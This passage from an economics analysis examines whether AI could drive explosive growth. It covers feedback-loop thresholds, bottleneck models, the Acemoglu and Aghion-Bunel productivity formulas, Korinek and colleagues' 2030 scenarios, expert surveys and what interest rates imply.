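The terms come from the effects of a 1 per cent rise in total AI labour, which depends on the number and quality of chips and the efficiency of software. The extra labour eventually improves software by f_S/β_S per cent and chip quality by f_H/β_H per cent. It also raises output by f_Y per cent directly, and by a further f_A/((1−α)β_A) per cent through better technology in the rest of the economy. Dividing by 1−α accounts for the extra machines and buildings that a more productive economy accumulates. If the economy spends a constant share of output on chips, the number of chips rises by the same percentage as output.

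The four terms add up to the total increase in AI labour that results from the original 1%. If the total is more than 1%, each round of improvement leads to a bigger one. If it is less, each round is smaller, and growth depends on something outside the loop, such as a growing population.

Bloom and colleagues' work on research productivity gives a β of about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy. For software, a β of 1 is a reasonable middle value.

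| Where AI does the work | Value of the term if AI does all of it | Share that reaches the threshold alone |
|---|---|---|
| Producing goods and services | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
| All other research | 0.54 | cannot reach it alone |
| All four together | 7.54 | 13% of each |

If AI does the same share of the work everywhere, any share above about 13% (1/7.54) is enough for growth to keep accelerating. Automating slightly more than 20% of chip research would be enough on its own, because chip progress gets harder so slowly. Fully automating software research would exactly reach the threshold, so a small amount of automation anywhere else would be enough to exceed it.

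These low percentages depend heavily on the value of β for chips. Trammell and Korinek point out that the usual estimate ignores any help the chip industry got from advances in other fields. If the true β were 0.4, AI would need to do 40% of chip research, or about 20% of the work everywhere. Decades of computer-aided design have not made chip progress self-sustaining, so either computers' share of the work, by value, has stayed below 20%, or the condition leaves out something important.

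### How long the acceleration would take

The test's main omission is timing. Passing it means little by itself, because how soon growth speeds up depends heavily on the margin. Suppose AI does 21% of chip research and nothing else, and chips start out improving 35% a year. That passes the test, since 0.21/0.2 is 1.05. But the rate of improvement would take more than 160 years to double, and by then chip performance would have doubled 100 times, which physics surely rules out. If AI did 50% of chip research, the rate would double in less than six years.

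Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, assuming that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in each of the other areas. Growth in the model becomes infinite within six years, which in practice means that the equations stop applying before then. With the β values used above, these shares add up to 1.33, comfortably above the threshold. The loop also starts out quickly because recent AI progress has been fast.

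The six years start only once AI does all software research, which it doesn't yet do. The result is also sensitive to β_S, the inverse of r, the returns to software research. If r is 0.7 instead of 1, the total falls to 1.03 and growth accelerates much more slowly. If r is 0.4, the low end of a published range, the total is 0.73 and growth doesn't keep accelerating.

The condition also assumes that progress keeps getting harder at the same rate and never reaches a limit. It doesn't account for delays. A better chip design adds no AI labour until a factory has made the chips, and a new factory takes years to build.

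### Weak links

The basic condition also assumes that cheap, plentiful tasks can make up fairly well for scarce ones. Many economists doubt this. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

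The strength of this effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, or how easily one can replace another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what happens if some tasks suddenly become free and unlimited while everything else stays the same. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

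| Tasks that become free | Output if σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive labour (33%) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of all tasks | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, while GATE's default setting is equivalent to about 0.6. Making half of all tasks free raises output by 35% at 0.3 but nearly triples it at 0.6, so this difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the two models. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 by Alwyn Young, but it measures substitution between labour and capital as a whole. Nobody has good data on how well tasks will substitute for one another when AI does most of them.

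The formula describes the economy before anyone changes jobs, so it makes the bottleneck look worse than it would be in the long run. With σ = 0.5, making half of all tasks free doubles output. If the people who used to do those tasks then move to the other half, each remaining task has twice as many workers and output doubles again, to four times its original level. The second doubling assumes that an accountant can become as good an electrician as those already working, so the real gain would be smaller and take years.

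Weak links also make Davidson and colleagues' condition harder to keep meeting. If σ is below 1, automated tasks take up a smaller share of the economy's costs as they get cheaper, and their influence on output shrinks by the same amount. Suppose AI does half of the work in every area and σ is 0.5. If the automated half becomes ten times as productive and nothing else changes, its share of costs falls from 50% to 9%. The economy would start above the 13% threshold and end below it. To stay above it, the economy would need AI to keep taking over new tasks.

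Something like this has happened with computers. They have become far more powerful, but Jones shows that their share of the American economy has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since the mid-1980s. People found many more uses for them, while falling prices kept the total cost down.

### Slow explosions

Jones and Tonetti measured how important automation has been. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several industries and judge how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. For American business as a whole, they estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. At any given task, machines' productivity grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

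In their model, replacing a person with a machine brings no immediate gain, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (TFP) since then, even if machines had improved just as fast at the tasks they already did.

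These figures depend on ChatGPT's judgement of when each task was automated. When Jones and Tonetti halved the automation rate, the estimated advantage of machines fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The finding that growth needs machines to take over new tasks seems sound, but the exact rates are uncertain.

They then simulated two futures in which automation also speeds up research. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In a version that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in 2040 was 13%.

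The fast simulation starts with growth at 4.2% a year, about twice as fast as the economy has actually grown, so its dates are probably too early. Growth in the slow simulation also accelerates for at least 50 years. In that simulation's main version, growth would eventually settle at about 19% a year, but only in the very distant future. Whether AI can ever do the last few per cent of tasks makes almost no visible difference for 75 years. After that it makes a very large difference, because if people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

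Even in this model, which was built to show the strength of bottlenecks, growth can explode if AI can do everything. Jones expects the large gains only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Critics reply that AI could remove the weak links much faster than earlier machines did. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because robots should be able to do general physical work by around 2030. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

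Jones and Tonetti's own equations can show how fast is fast enough. When capital's share of income is stable, income per person grows at

g + x/(1−σ)

where g is the rate at which people get better at their tasks and x is the rate at which the share of tasks done by people shrinks. Automation adds more than x to growth because the remaining workers concentrate on fewer tasks. In American business x has been about 1.7% a year, so the share of tasks that need people has halved about every 41 years. In the computer industry it has been 4%, which means halving every 17 years. The table shows how quickly the share would have to halve to sustain faster growth, with g at 0.5%.

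| Growth in income per person | Human share of tasks halves every (σ = 0.3) | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 23 years | 32 years |
| 10% a year | 11 years | 15 years |
| 30% a year | 4 years | 5 years |

Growth of 5% would require the whole economy to automate at a somewhat slower pace than the computer industry has already achieved. Growth of 30% would require automation to run about ten times as fast as in the past. Both requirements are for steady growth. For growth to keep accelerating, each halving would have to take less time than the one before.

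Automating computer work alone might be enough for one fast halving of the tasks that people still do. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns about half of all wages. If it also makes up half of those tasks, automating all of it within four years could support growth of 30% a year over that period when σ is 0.3, leaving output about 2.7 times as high. Their formula for free tasks gives only 1.19 times for the same automation, because it leaves out displaced workers moving to other jobs and companies building the machines to match. Both would be hard to do in four years, so actual growth would probably be well below 30%.

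A second halving would have to come mostly from physical work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that could need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, arguing that robot software now mainly needs more computing power and data. That is possible, but Bayesian Investor's main evidence is AI's rapid progress on benchmarks of mostly computer-based tasks, and this progress may not carry over to robots. If capable robots arrive ten years later, automated office work could produce a burst of growth followed by a lull.

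Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. This is true if companies can expand whatever becomes scarce next, as they can with power stations. It isn't true in general, because when σ is low, any slow input can hold back growth, including permits, clinical trials and mine construction.

Coey's point about targeted research is a good criticism of the model, but companies have always had reasons to automate their most expensive tasks, and the historical rate of 1.7% a year already reflects those efforts. Targeting would make a big difference only if AI were better than earlier technology at the tasks that have resisted automation longest. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate kind of labour that grows with investment. They would directly relieve the shortage of human labour, but only in tasks they can do.

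In theory, fast automation can therefore overcome weak links even when σ is low, but only if the number of machines keeps up. Trammell and Korinek describe research by Korinek and Donghyun Suh showing that if automation outpaces investment, there are too few machines to do every task they could do. Growth then depends on how quickly the economy can build more machines, and automating further tasks adds little until it has built them.

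## What has to hold for AI capability to become economic output?

Growth models mostly describe an economy in which AI already does a large share of the work. To estimate when that might happen, or how much AI will add to GDP by 2030, a forecaster has to make assumptions about each step between a new chip and a finished product.

| Step | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| From compute to capability | More chips and better methods keep producing better models |
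| From capability to tasks AI can do | Skill at well-specified tasks carries over to messier work |
| From tasks to adoption | Using AI costs less than paying a person, and laws, insurers and managers allow it |
| From adoption to gain per task | AI saves more time than people spend checking its work |
| From gain per task to GDP | Companies invest, displaced workers find other productive work, and someone buys the extra output |

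Medical imaging shows how the later steps can fail. AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, according to AI Frontiers. But a hospital that wants to rely on it needs regulators to approve the device, an insurer to pay for it and a clear answer about who is liable for a missed tumour. Even then, the hospital treats more patients only if radiologists use the time they save productively.

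### One formula, two answers

Many published estimates of AI's effect on economic output start from what AI can do and multiply a few numbers together. They rely on Hulten's theorem, which links cost savings in one part of the economy to total factor productivity (TFP). If something that makes up 2% of the economy's costs becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%. The theorem is exact only for small changes.

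Acemoglu applies it to AI by multiplying four numbers, and Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula with different inputs:

TFP gain over ten years = E × P × C × L

- E is the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI.
- P is the share of those tasks for which AI is worth paying for.
- C is the average saving in labour costs on those tasks.
- L is labour's share of the value produced, adjusted for exposure to AI.

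MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* puts the inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks (E) | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Worth paying for (P) | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs (C) | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share (L) | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The results differ tenfold, even though no input differs by more than a factor of three. On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap and profitability for a third.

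Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study that assessed, task by task, whether language models could save significant time. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study of the abilities each occupation needs. The 60% is also a share of tasks rather than of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the two are similar. So the biggest disagreement is partly about what to measure. AI can have an ability that an occupation needs and still be unable to do the job's tasks. About 62% of American workers have management, professional, sales or office jobs, so using 60% amounts to saying that AI will affect nearly all of that work.

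Both papers base their profitability estimates on a study of computer vision, which found that AI was worth using for only 23% of exposed tasks at the time. Acemoglu keeps that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50%. If costs fell by half each year, the share would reach 80%. Acemoglu's constant 23% is now the hardest of these inputs to defend, because the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. Companies also pay to fit AI into their work, and that cost falls more slowly. But even with 80%, Acemoglu's other inputs give a gain of only 2.3% over ten years.

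The savings figures come from a few early experiments. Acemoglu averages a 40% gain for analysts and a 14% gain for customer-support agents. Aghion and Bunel use 25% for the agents, who improved after the first month. They also include the 56% gain that GitHub's researchers found when programmers built a simple web server. Acemoglu left that experiment out because its task was narrow. That seems right, since studies of ordinary programming have found much smaller gains in finished work.

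The product of the first two inputs is 4.6% of GDP for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. Acemoglu's low figure reflects a distinction between easy tasks, where success is simple to measure, and hard ones that depend on context, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class. AI Frontiers contrasts this with the economist Anton Korinek's view that difficulty is a continuum and that AI will keep progressing to harder tasks. AI still does worse on tasks that need judgment, which supports Acemoglu's distinction, but the length of the tasks it can complete has grown so quickly that it is not safe to assume a boundary drawn in 2024 will still hold in 2034.

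When Aghion and Bunel vary all the inputs within the ranges they find in the literature, the gain in productivity growth runs from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. They also make estimates based on earlier technologies instead of tasks. If AI matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 points a year to productivity growth, and if it matches computers in the United States around 2000, it will add 0.8. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, and they count thirty years from the spread of machine learning in the 1990s, which puts AI's gains in the next few years. The timing depends on that starting point, and counting from the release of ChatGPT would put the gains in 2052.

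Other forecasters make similar calculations. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) weights each job by its earnings and by the share of its work that AI could do. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic used the same formula as Acemoglu in January 2026 to estimate 1.8 points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjustments. When several such forecasts agree, it may be only because the forecasters used the same studies of exposure and savings.

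*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the formula leaves out the most important ways AI could raise growth, especially by speeding up research. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. The formula is a reasonable guide to what AI can save on work that people already do, but it can't estimate the value of something new, such as a new drug.

### Three scenarios for 2030

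*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute in September, builds a fuller model on the same foundation. It divides American workers into a cognitive group (the 62% in management, professional, sales and office jobs) and everyone else. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive group's tasks. The scenarios are not predictions, and the economists attach no probabilities to them.

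The result depends mostly on three inputs: the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, how often people use AI for those tasks, and the productivity gain from each use, measured as a natural logarithm. A log gain of 0.30 is a 35% increase in productivity, 0.45 is 57%, and 0.80 is 123%.

| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks affected | Adoption | Log gain | Product | TFP gain | GDP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
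| Modest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.054 | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 13.4% | 32.4% |

Each scenario's gain is relative to the same economy without AI. Multiplying the product by labour's 60% share of income gives TFP gains of 0.7%, 3.2% and 14.4%. The exact results are slightly lower because tasks can't fully replace one another in the model, which uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

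GDP rises by more than TFP because companies also buy more machines, buildings and computers. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns a little over 40% of income, so this adds between five and six percentage points to the 3.1% from TFP. Slightly higher unemployment offsets a little of this, so the total GDP gain is 8.3%.

The extreme inputs are each between 2.5 and 3 times the modest ones. Because the inputs are multiplied together, the extreme GDP gain is 20 times the modest one. Two forecasters who disagree moderately about every input, always in the same direction, will therefore disagree greatly about the GDP gain.

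All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, with AI affecting 14% of tasks and people using it for 10% of the work on them. AI is then involved in 1.4% of the economy's work, which would raise TFP by about 0.3%. That fits the small effects economists have found so far. By the start of 2030, the share of work involving AI rises to 4%, 12% or 30%, depending on the scenario.

Some of that rise comes from a change in what the numbers measure. The 14% is based on what people already use Anthropic's Claude for, while the 2030 figures come from ratings of what language models could do. If AI can already do much more than people ask of it, the affected share today is above 14% and adoption is lower. Their product today would be the same, but growth would depend more on companies changing their habits and less on better models.

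The gain per task is also uncertain. The starting values of 0.30 to 0.45 come from field trials and leading firms. Analysis of conversations with Claude suggests a value of 1.6, which would make the work about five times as productive. Korinek and colleagues use roughly a quarter of that value. Their caution seems justified, because in the largest study of firms, coding agents produced much more code but no clear increase in finished projects.

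The time people spend checking AI's work also limits the gain. In research that MIT Sloan (2026) describes, Christian Catalini argues that AI can produce complex work at almost no cost, while the time a person needs to check it is fixed by biology. Suppose a task takes a person an hour and AI does it instantly. The check can then take at most 27 minutes to reach the extreme scenario's log gain of 0.80, or 44 minutes to reach the modest scenario's 0.30. Companies can skip some checks if they trust the model or can tolerate the errors.

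GDP growth in the year to 2030 is 2.4% in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one, compared with 2% without AI. Growth of 15.4% would double the economy in four and a half years, but nothing in this model is a reason to expect it to last that long. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work by 2030 and can never do more than 62%, because the model has no advanced robots. AI's share could double only once more, which is largely why the economists stop at 2030.

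### Who would build the machines?

The extreme scenario needs investment of around half of US GDP a year for three and a half years, on top of normal investment. By 2030, its capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. US GDP without AI would be about $33.6 trillion by then, judging by the figures in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model. The model assumes about $3.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, so the extra capital is worth roughly $66 trillion. Nearly all of it would have to be added in those three and a half years, at about $19 trillion a year.

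The substantial scenario needs about $16 trillion of investment, or $4.6 trillion a year. Five technology companies plan to spend up to $828 billion in 2026. If they raised their budgets by 70% every year, they would invest about $7.9 trillion from 2027 to 2029, about half of what the scenario needs. Other companies would invest too, and much of the new capital would be ordinary offices and equipment rather than data centres. But reaching even the substantial scenario by 2030 looks demanding.

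Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price. They acknowledge that this is more than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, but they choose it because investors around the world pay for computers and companies can build data centres in a year or two. The table shows how the GDP gain changes with the size of this supply response.

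| Growth in capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4% | 21.3% |
| 3% (main version) | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| 6% | 9.1% | 37.2% |
| Unlimited | 10.0% | 43.3% |

Even the top row requires about $39 trillion of extra capital in the extreme scenario. If investment fell well short of that, most of the remaining gain would have to come from productivity, which adds only 13%. The slow supply of capital therefore seems a stronger objection to this scenario than doubts about what AI will be able to do.

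### Why faster research adds so little

AI speeds up research in all three scenarios, but the effect is small by 2030. The stock of ideas, which determines how productive people are at every task, ends up 0.07%, 0.2% and 0.6% higher than without AI.

In the model, research gets a fixed share of GDP that doesn't depend on AI. In the extreme scenario, GDP and therefore the research budget are about a third larger by 2030. Ideas then grow by about 2% a year instead of 1.67%, but that difference has had only a year or two to accumulate. If the larger budget lasted for decades, the increase in the stock of ideas would eventually level off at about 10%, because new ideas keep getting harder to find.

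Korinek and colleagues call these effects "likely a lower bound". In their model, new ideas make people more productive but don't help AI take over more tasks. The scenarios assume a rate of AI improvement, so any gains from AI improving itself are already included in that rate. The model therefore cannot produce the explosive growth found in some of the same economists' other work.

The result also depends on how the model ties research to GDP. If AI instead doubled research output from the start of 2027, and ideas got harder to find at the same rate as in the model, the stock of ideas would be about 4% higher by 2030. That is seven times the extreme scenario's figure, but still small compared with a GDP gain of 32%. More than one economist who reviewed the model told Anthropic that it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others thought the extreme scenario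 was a thought experiment, or that the modest one already understated what the data show.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that growth above 10% a year is possible in theory once machines can replace people. But they argue that such growth would in practice require five assumptions to all hold, and they expect at least some to fail over the next 10 to 15 years.

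The first proposed condition is fast automation across the whole economy. In the extreme scenario, however, growth passes 15% with AI doing 30% of the work and no robots. That result and the GATE model that Potlogea and Ho used both suggest that automation may not have to reach the whole economy, but it does have to be fast. AI's share of the work grows more than 20-fold in three and a half years in the extreme scenario, whereas AI Frontiers estimates that computers took about 20 years to spread and electricity about 40.

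Forecasters disagree about how much rules and habits will slow AI adoption. The OECD, which stresses these obstacles, expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, while Goldman Sachs, which expects firms seeking profit to overcome them, has forecast 1.5 points. AI might speed up its own adoption by preparing regulatory applications and handling compliance. This would help where paperwork causes the delay, but would do little for a hospital waiting for a medical board's decision.

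The next assumption is that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. GDP growth weights each product's growth by its share of spending. If half of all spending goes to automated goods, whose output grows 20% a year, and the rest of the economy grows 1%, GDP grows 10.5%. If automated goods become so cheap that they take only a fifth of spending, GDP grows 4.8%, even though their output still grows 20% a year.

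Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* recounts a similar change in farming, which employed 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Imas expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, which he defined on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement, such as teaching, care and live performance. An experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel supports this idea: people paid extra for something that others couldn't have, but that premium fell by half when a machine had made it.

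The best reply is that companies keep inventing new things to buy. Incomes have risen enormously since 1900, and people have spent much of the increase on cars, flights and electronics rather than on human company. If AI helps invent new products and makes them, automated goods could keep a large share of spending. Also, the experiment is about exclusive goods, whereas someone who needs a diagnosis may well prefer getting an accurate one from a machine today to waiting until next month for a kind doctor.

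Moll and Imas also assume that somebody buys the output and that firms invest to produce it. In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn about the same in 2030 as they would have without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. Rich owners tend to save more of any extra income than workers do, so demand could fall short. The model leaves out slumps in demand, so it can't be used to test this.

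A shortage of buyers isn't inevitable, because owners can invest their savings in new machines, and that spending is also demand. Governments could also redistribute some of the gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They note that no government has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

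The more immediate danger is probably that investors lose confidence before the gains arrive. In October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). That forecast assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate. An IMF official said the risks included a fall in AI shares, rising bond yields and cyberthreats to the financial system.

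Moll and Imas also assume that AI won't cause incidents, such as cyberattacks, that destroy a lot of economic value. Of their five assumptions, this seems the easiest to meet in any single year. If the economy would otherwise grow 15%, an attack would have to wipe out about 4% of a year's output, or well over $1 trillion, to bring growth down to 10%. Growth might also rebound the year after, and defenders can use AI too. Attacks could do more damage by making companies afraid to connect AI agents to payment systems or power grids, which would slow adoption for years.

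The last assumption is that AI will automate research and cause explosive technological progress. In the extreme scenario, faster research outside AI contributes almost nothing to the double-digit growth in 2030. The scenario does require AI to improve very quickly, which Anthropic thinks would probably require AI that improves itself. A few years of double-digit growth could therefore come from progress in AI alone. To keep growing that fast after AI had taken over most office work, the economy would need new technology in many other fields, starting with robotics.

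### The odds of a whole chain

Double-digit growth can be unlikely even if each of the five assumptions is likely to hold. Suppose that growth needs all five, that each has a 70% chance of holding, and that they are independent. The chance that all five hold is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

The assumptions are not independent, though. Very capable AI would make both fast automation and fast research more likely. For example, AI progress might be equally likely to turn out fast or slow, with each assumption having a 90% chance of holding if it is fast and a 50% chance if it is slow. Each assumption would still have a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold would be nearly double what it would be if they were independent.

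| How the five assumptions are related | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|
| Independent | 17% |
| Each 90% likely if AI progress is fast, 50% if slow | 31% |
| All hold or all fail | 70% |

Some assumptions, if they hold, make others less likely to hold. Faster automation could put so many people out of work that demand falls, and more capable AI could make cyberattacks worse. If such conflicts dominate, the chance that all the assumptions hold is below 17%. The safest way to calculate it is to estimate the probability of each assumption given that the earlier ones hold. For example, the estimate for demand should be the probability that it keeps up in an economy that has just automated a third of its work, which could be quite different from the probability today.

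Long lists of conditions can also make almost any outcome look improbable. Splitting one 70% assumption into two that are each 70% likely lowers the estimate, even if nothing about the world has changed. The estimate is also too low if some of the conditions aren't necessary. If double-digit growth can start without explosive progress in research, only four assumptions remain, and the chance rises from 17% to 24% when they are treated as independent.

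Most of these conditions can also hold partly. If adoption in the extreme scenario reached only 0.2 instead of 0.6, the product of the three inputs would fall from 0.24 to 0.08, which is still more than the substantial scenario's 0.054. A shortfall in one condition would therefore rule out 15% growth without making AI's effect small. This makes multiplying the inputs better for estimating how much AI will add, while multiplying odds is suited to estimating whether growth will reach a fixed threshold.

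*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of a bet Moll has made on such a question. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US GDP per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. A rebound from a recession therefore doesn't count. MacAskill's side put up $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and a partner, so it breaks even on average if the chance of winning is 20%. If winning depended on five independent assumptions all holding, each would need to be about 72% likely for the overall chance to reach 20%.

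## What do economists, AI researchers and markets expect?

Most people who have estimated AI's overall effect expect US economic growth to stay close to its recent rate, but a small minority expect explosive growth. Their views appear in surveys and public bets, and bond prices give some indirect evidence of what investors think.

The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questions took about eight hours to answer. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished, and only two of the economists came from the list of well-known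 economists such as Nobel laureates.

### Three levels of AI by 2030

Respondents first divided their probability among three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Examples | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance software jobs that take an expert a day; robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | AI does almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; robo-taxis drive anywhere people can | 47% |
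| Rapid | AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks; research that took years takes months or days | 14% |

A capability counts in these scenarios only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios don't specify how many companies would use it. The middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario a 7% to 20% chance, while superforecasters gave it 13% on average and the public 18%.

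Respondents then forecast GDP growth, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The table gives median forecasts and combines the two groups of AI experts. The ranges run from the typical respondent's 10th percentile to the typical respondent's 90th.

| Group | Overall, 2025–29 | Rapid AI, 2025–29 | Rapid AI, 2045–49 | Range for 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
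| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The study sums up the experts' growth forecasts under rapid progress as around 4%. Without assuming a scenario, the typical economist gave a range of 1% to 4% for 2025–29. The 2.5% median is only slightly above the 2.4% average of the previous five years. Most official and private forecasts are lower, at about 2%.

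The rapid-AI forecasts for 2025–29 are not very informative about powerful AI, because the scenario allows it to arrive as late as the end of 2030. The forecasts for 2045–49 are more informative, but also stranger. By then, AI would have been better than people at most tasks, and no more expensive, for about 15 years. Growth could still stay at 3.5% if some essential work remained very hard to automate or governments kept AI out of much of the economy. Respondents may also have based their forecasts too heavily on past growth, since the survey showed them a chart of it next to each question. The researchers mention this possibility, and it probably explains part of the result.

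### The reasons economists gave

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by the time new technology takes to spread. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. Others pointed to slow construction of power plants and data centres, or to trade wars, an ageing population and falling immigration. Some thought very capable AI could itself reduce GDP by causing unrest or a catastrophe, or by leading many people to stop working.

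Slow adoption is a good reason to expect AI to add little to growth by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect the same for 2045–49, when even a 20-year delay would be nearly over. An ageing population would lower growth with or without AI, but probably by too little to cancel out a large gain from AI.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs big enough to outweigh the obstacles. Some of them doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure in a world that had changed so much.

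### Experts disagree more about the economy than about AI

Cunningham, who collected 14 forecasts of AI's effect on growth, concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. The survey found the opposite for economists' forecasts for 2025–29. Disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variation in those forecasts, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest comes from individual uncertainty, because each economist considered a wide range of growth rates possible even within a single scenario.

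The 0.3% is so small partly because these economists don't think AI capabilities matter much for growth. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance, and another gives it 7% and puts the other 13 points on the moderate scenario. The median growth forecast is 3.3% in the rapid scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, so their overall forecasts should differ by only about 0.1 points. By comparison, the middle half of forecasts for the rapid scenario alone spans 1.6 points, from 2.9% to 4.5%.

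The result therefore reflects the views of economists more than the full range of views in the debate. Cunningham's collection includes forecasts that AI will add 18 or 30 percentage points to yearly growth, and few survey respondents hold views that extreme. Respondents may also have interpreted "rapid" progress differently, especially in robotics, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI.

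People who make the same assumption about AI's capabilities can still reach very different conclusions about growth. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, two debaters considered a world where AI does the vast majority of the tasks humans do today. One put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and the other put it at 10% to 20%.

### What interest rates can reveal

Bond prices depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *AGI and the EMH* that real interest rates, the returns on loans after inflation, should be high if investors expect AI to transform the economy soon. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. Expecting AI to kill everyone would also raise rates, because savings would then be useless. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when the paper was written, so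 Chow and his coauthors concluded that either such AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

A standard equation for the argument is

r = δ + γg + p

where r is the real interest rate, δ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, g is the expected growth of consumption per person and p is the yearly chance of extinction. The number γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Economists often set it at 2, so that each extra point of expected growth adds two points to the interest rate.

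The equation predicts the level of interest rates poorly. With δ at 1% and growth at 2%, it gives a rate of 5%, well above the actual rate on US government bonds. It may predict changes in rates better. The table shows how much the yield on a ten-year real bond should rise if investors start to think that growth might jump from 2% to 10% a year for the whole decade.

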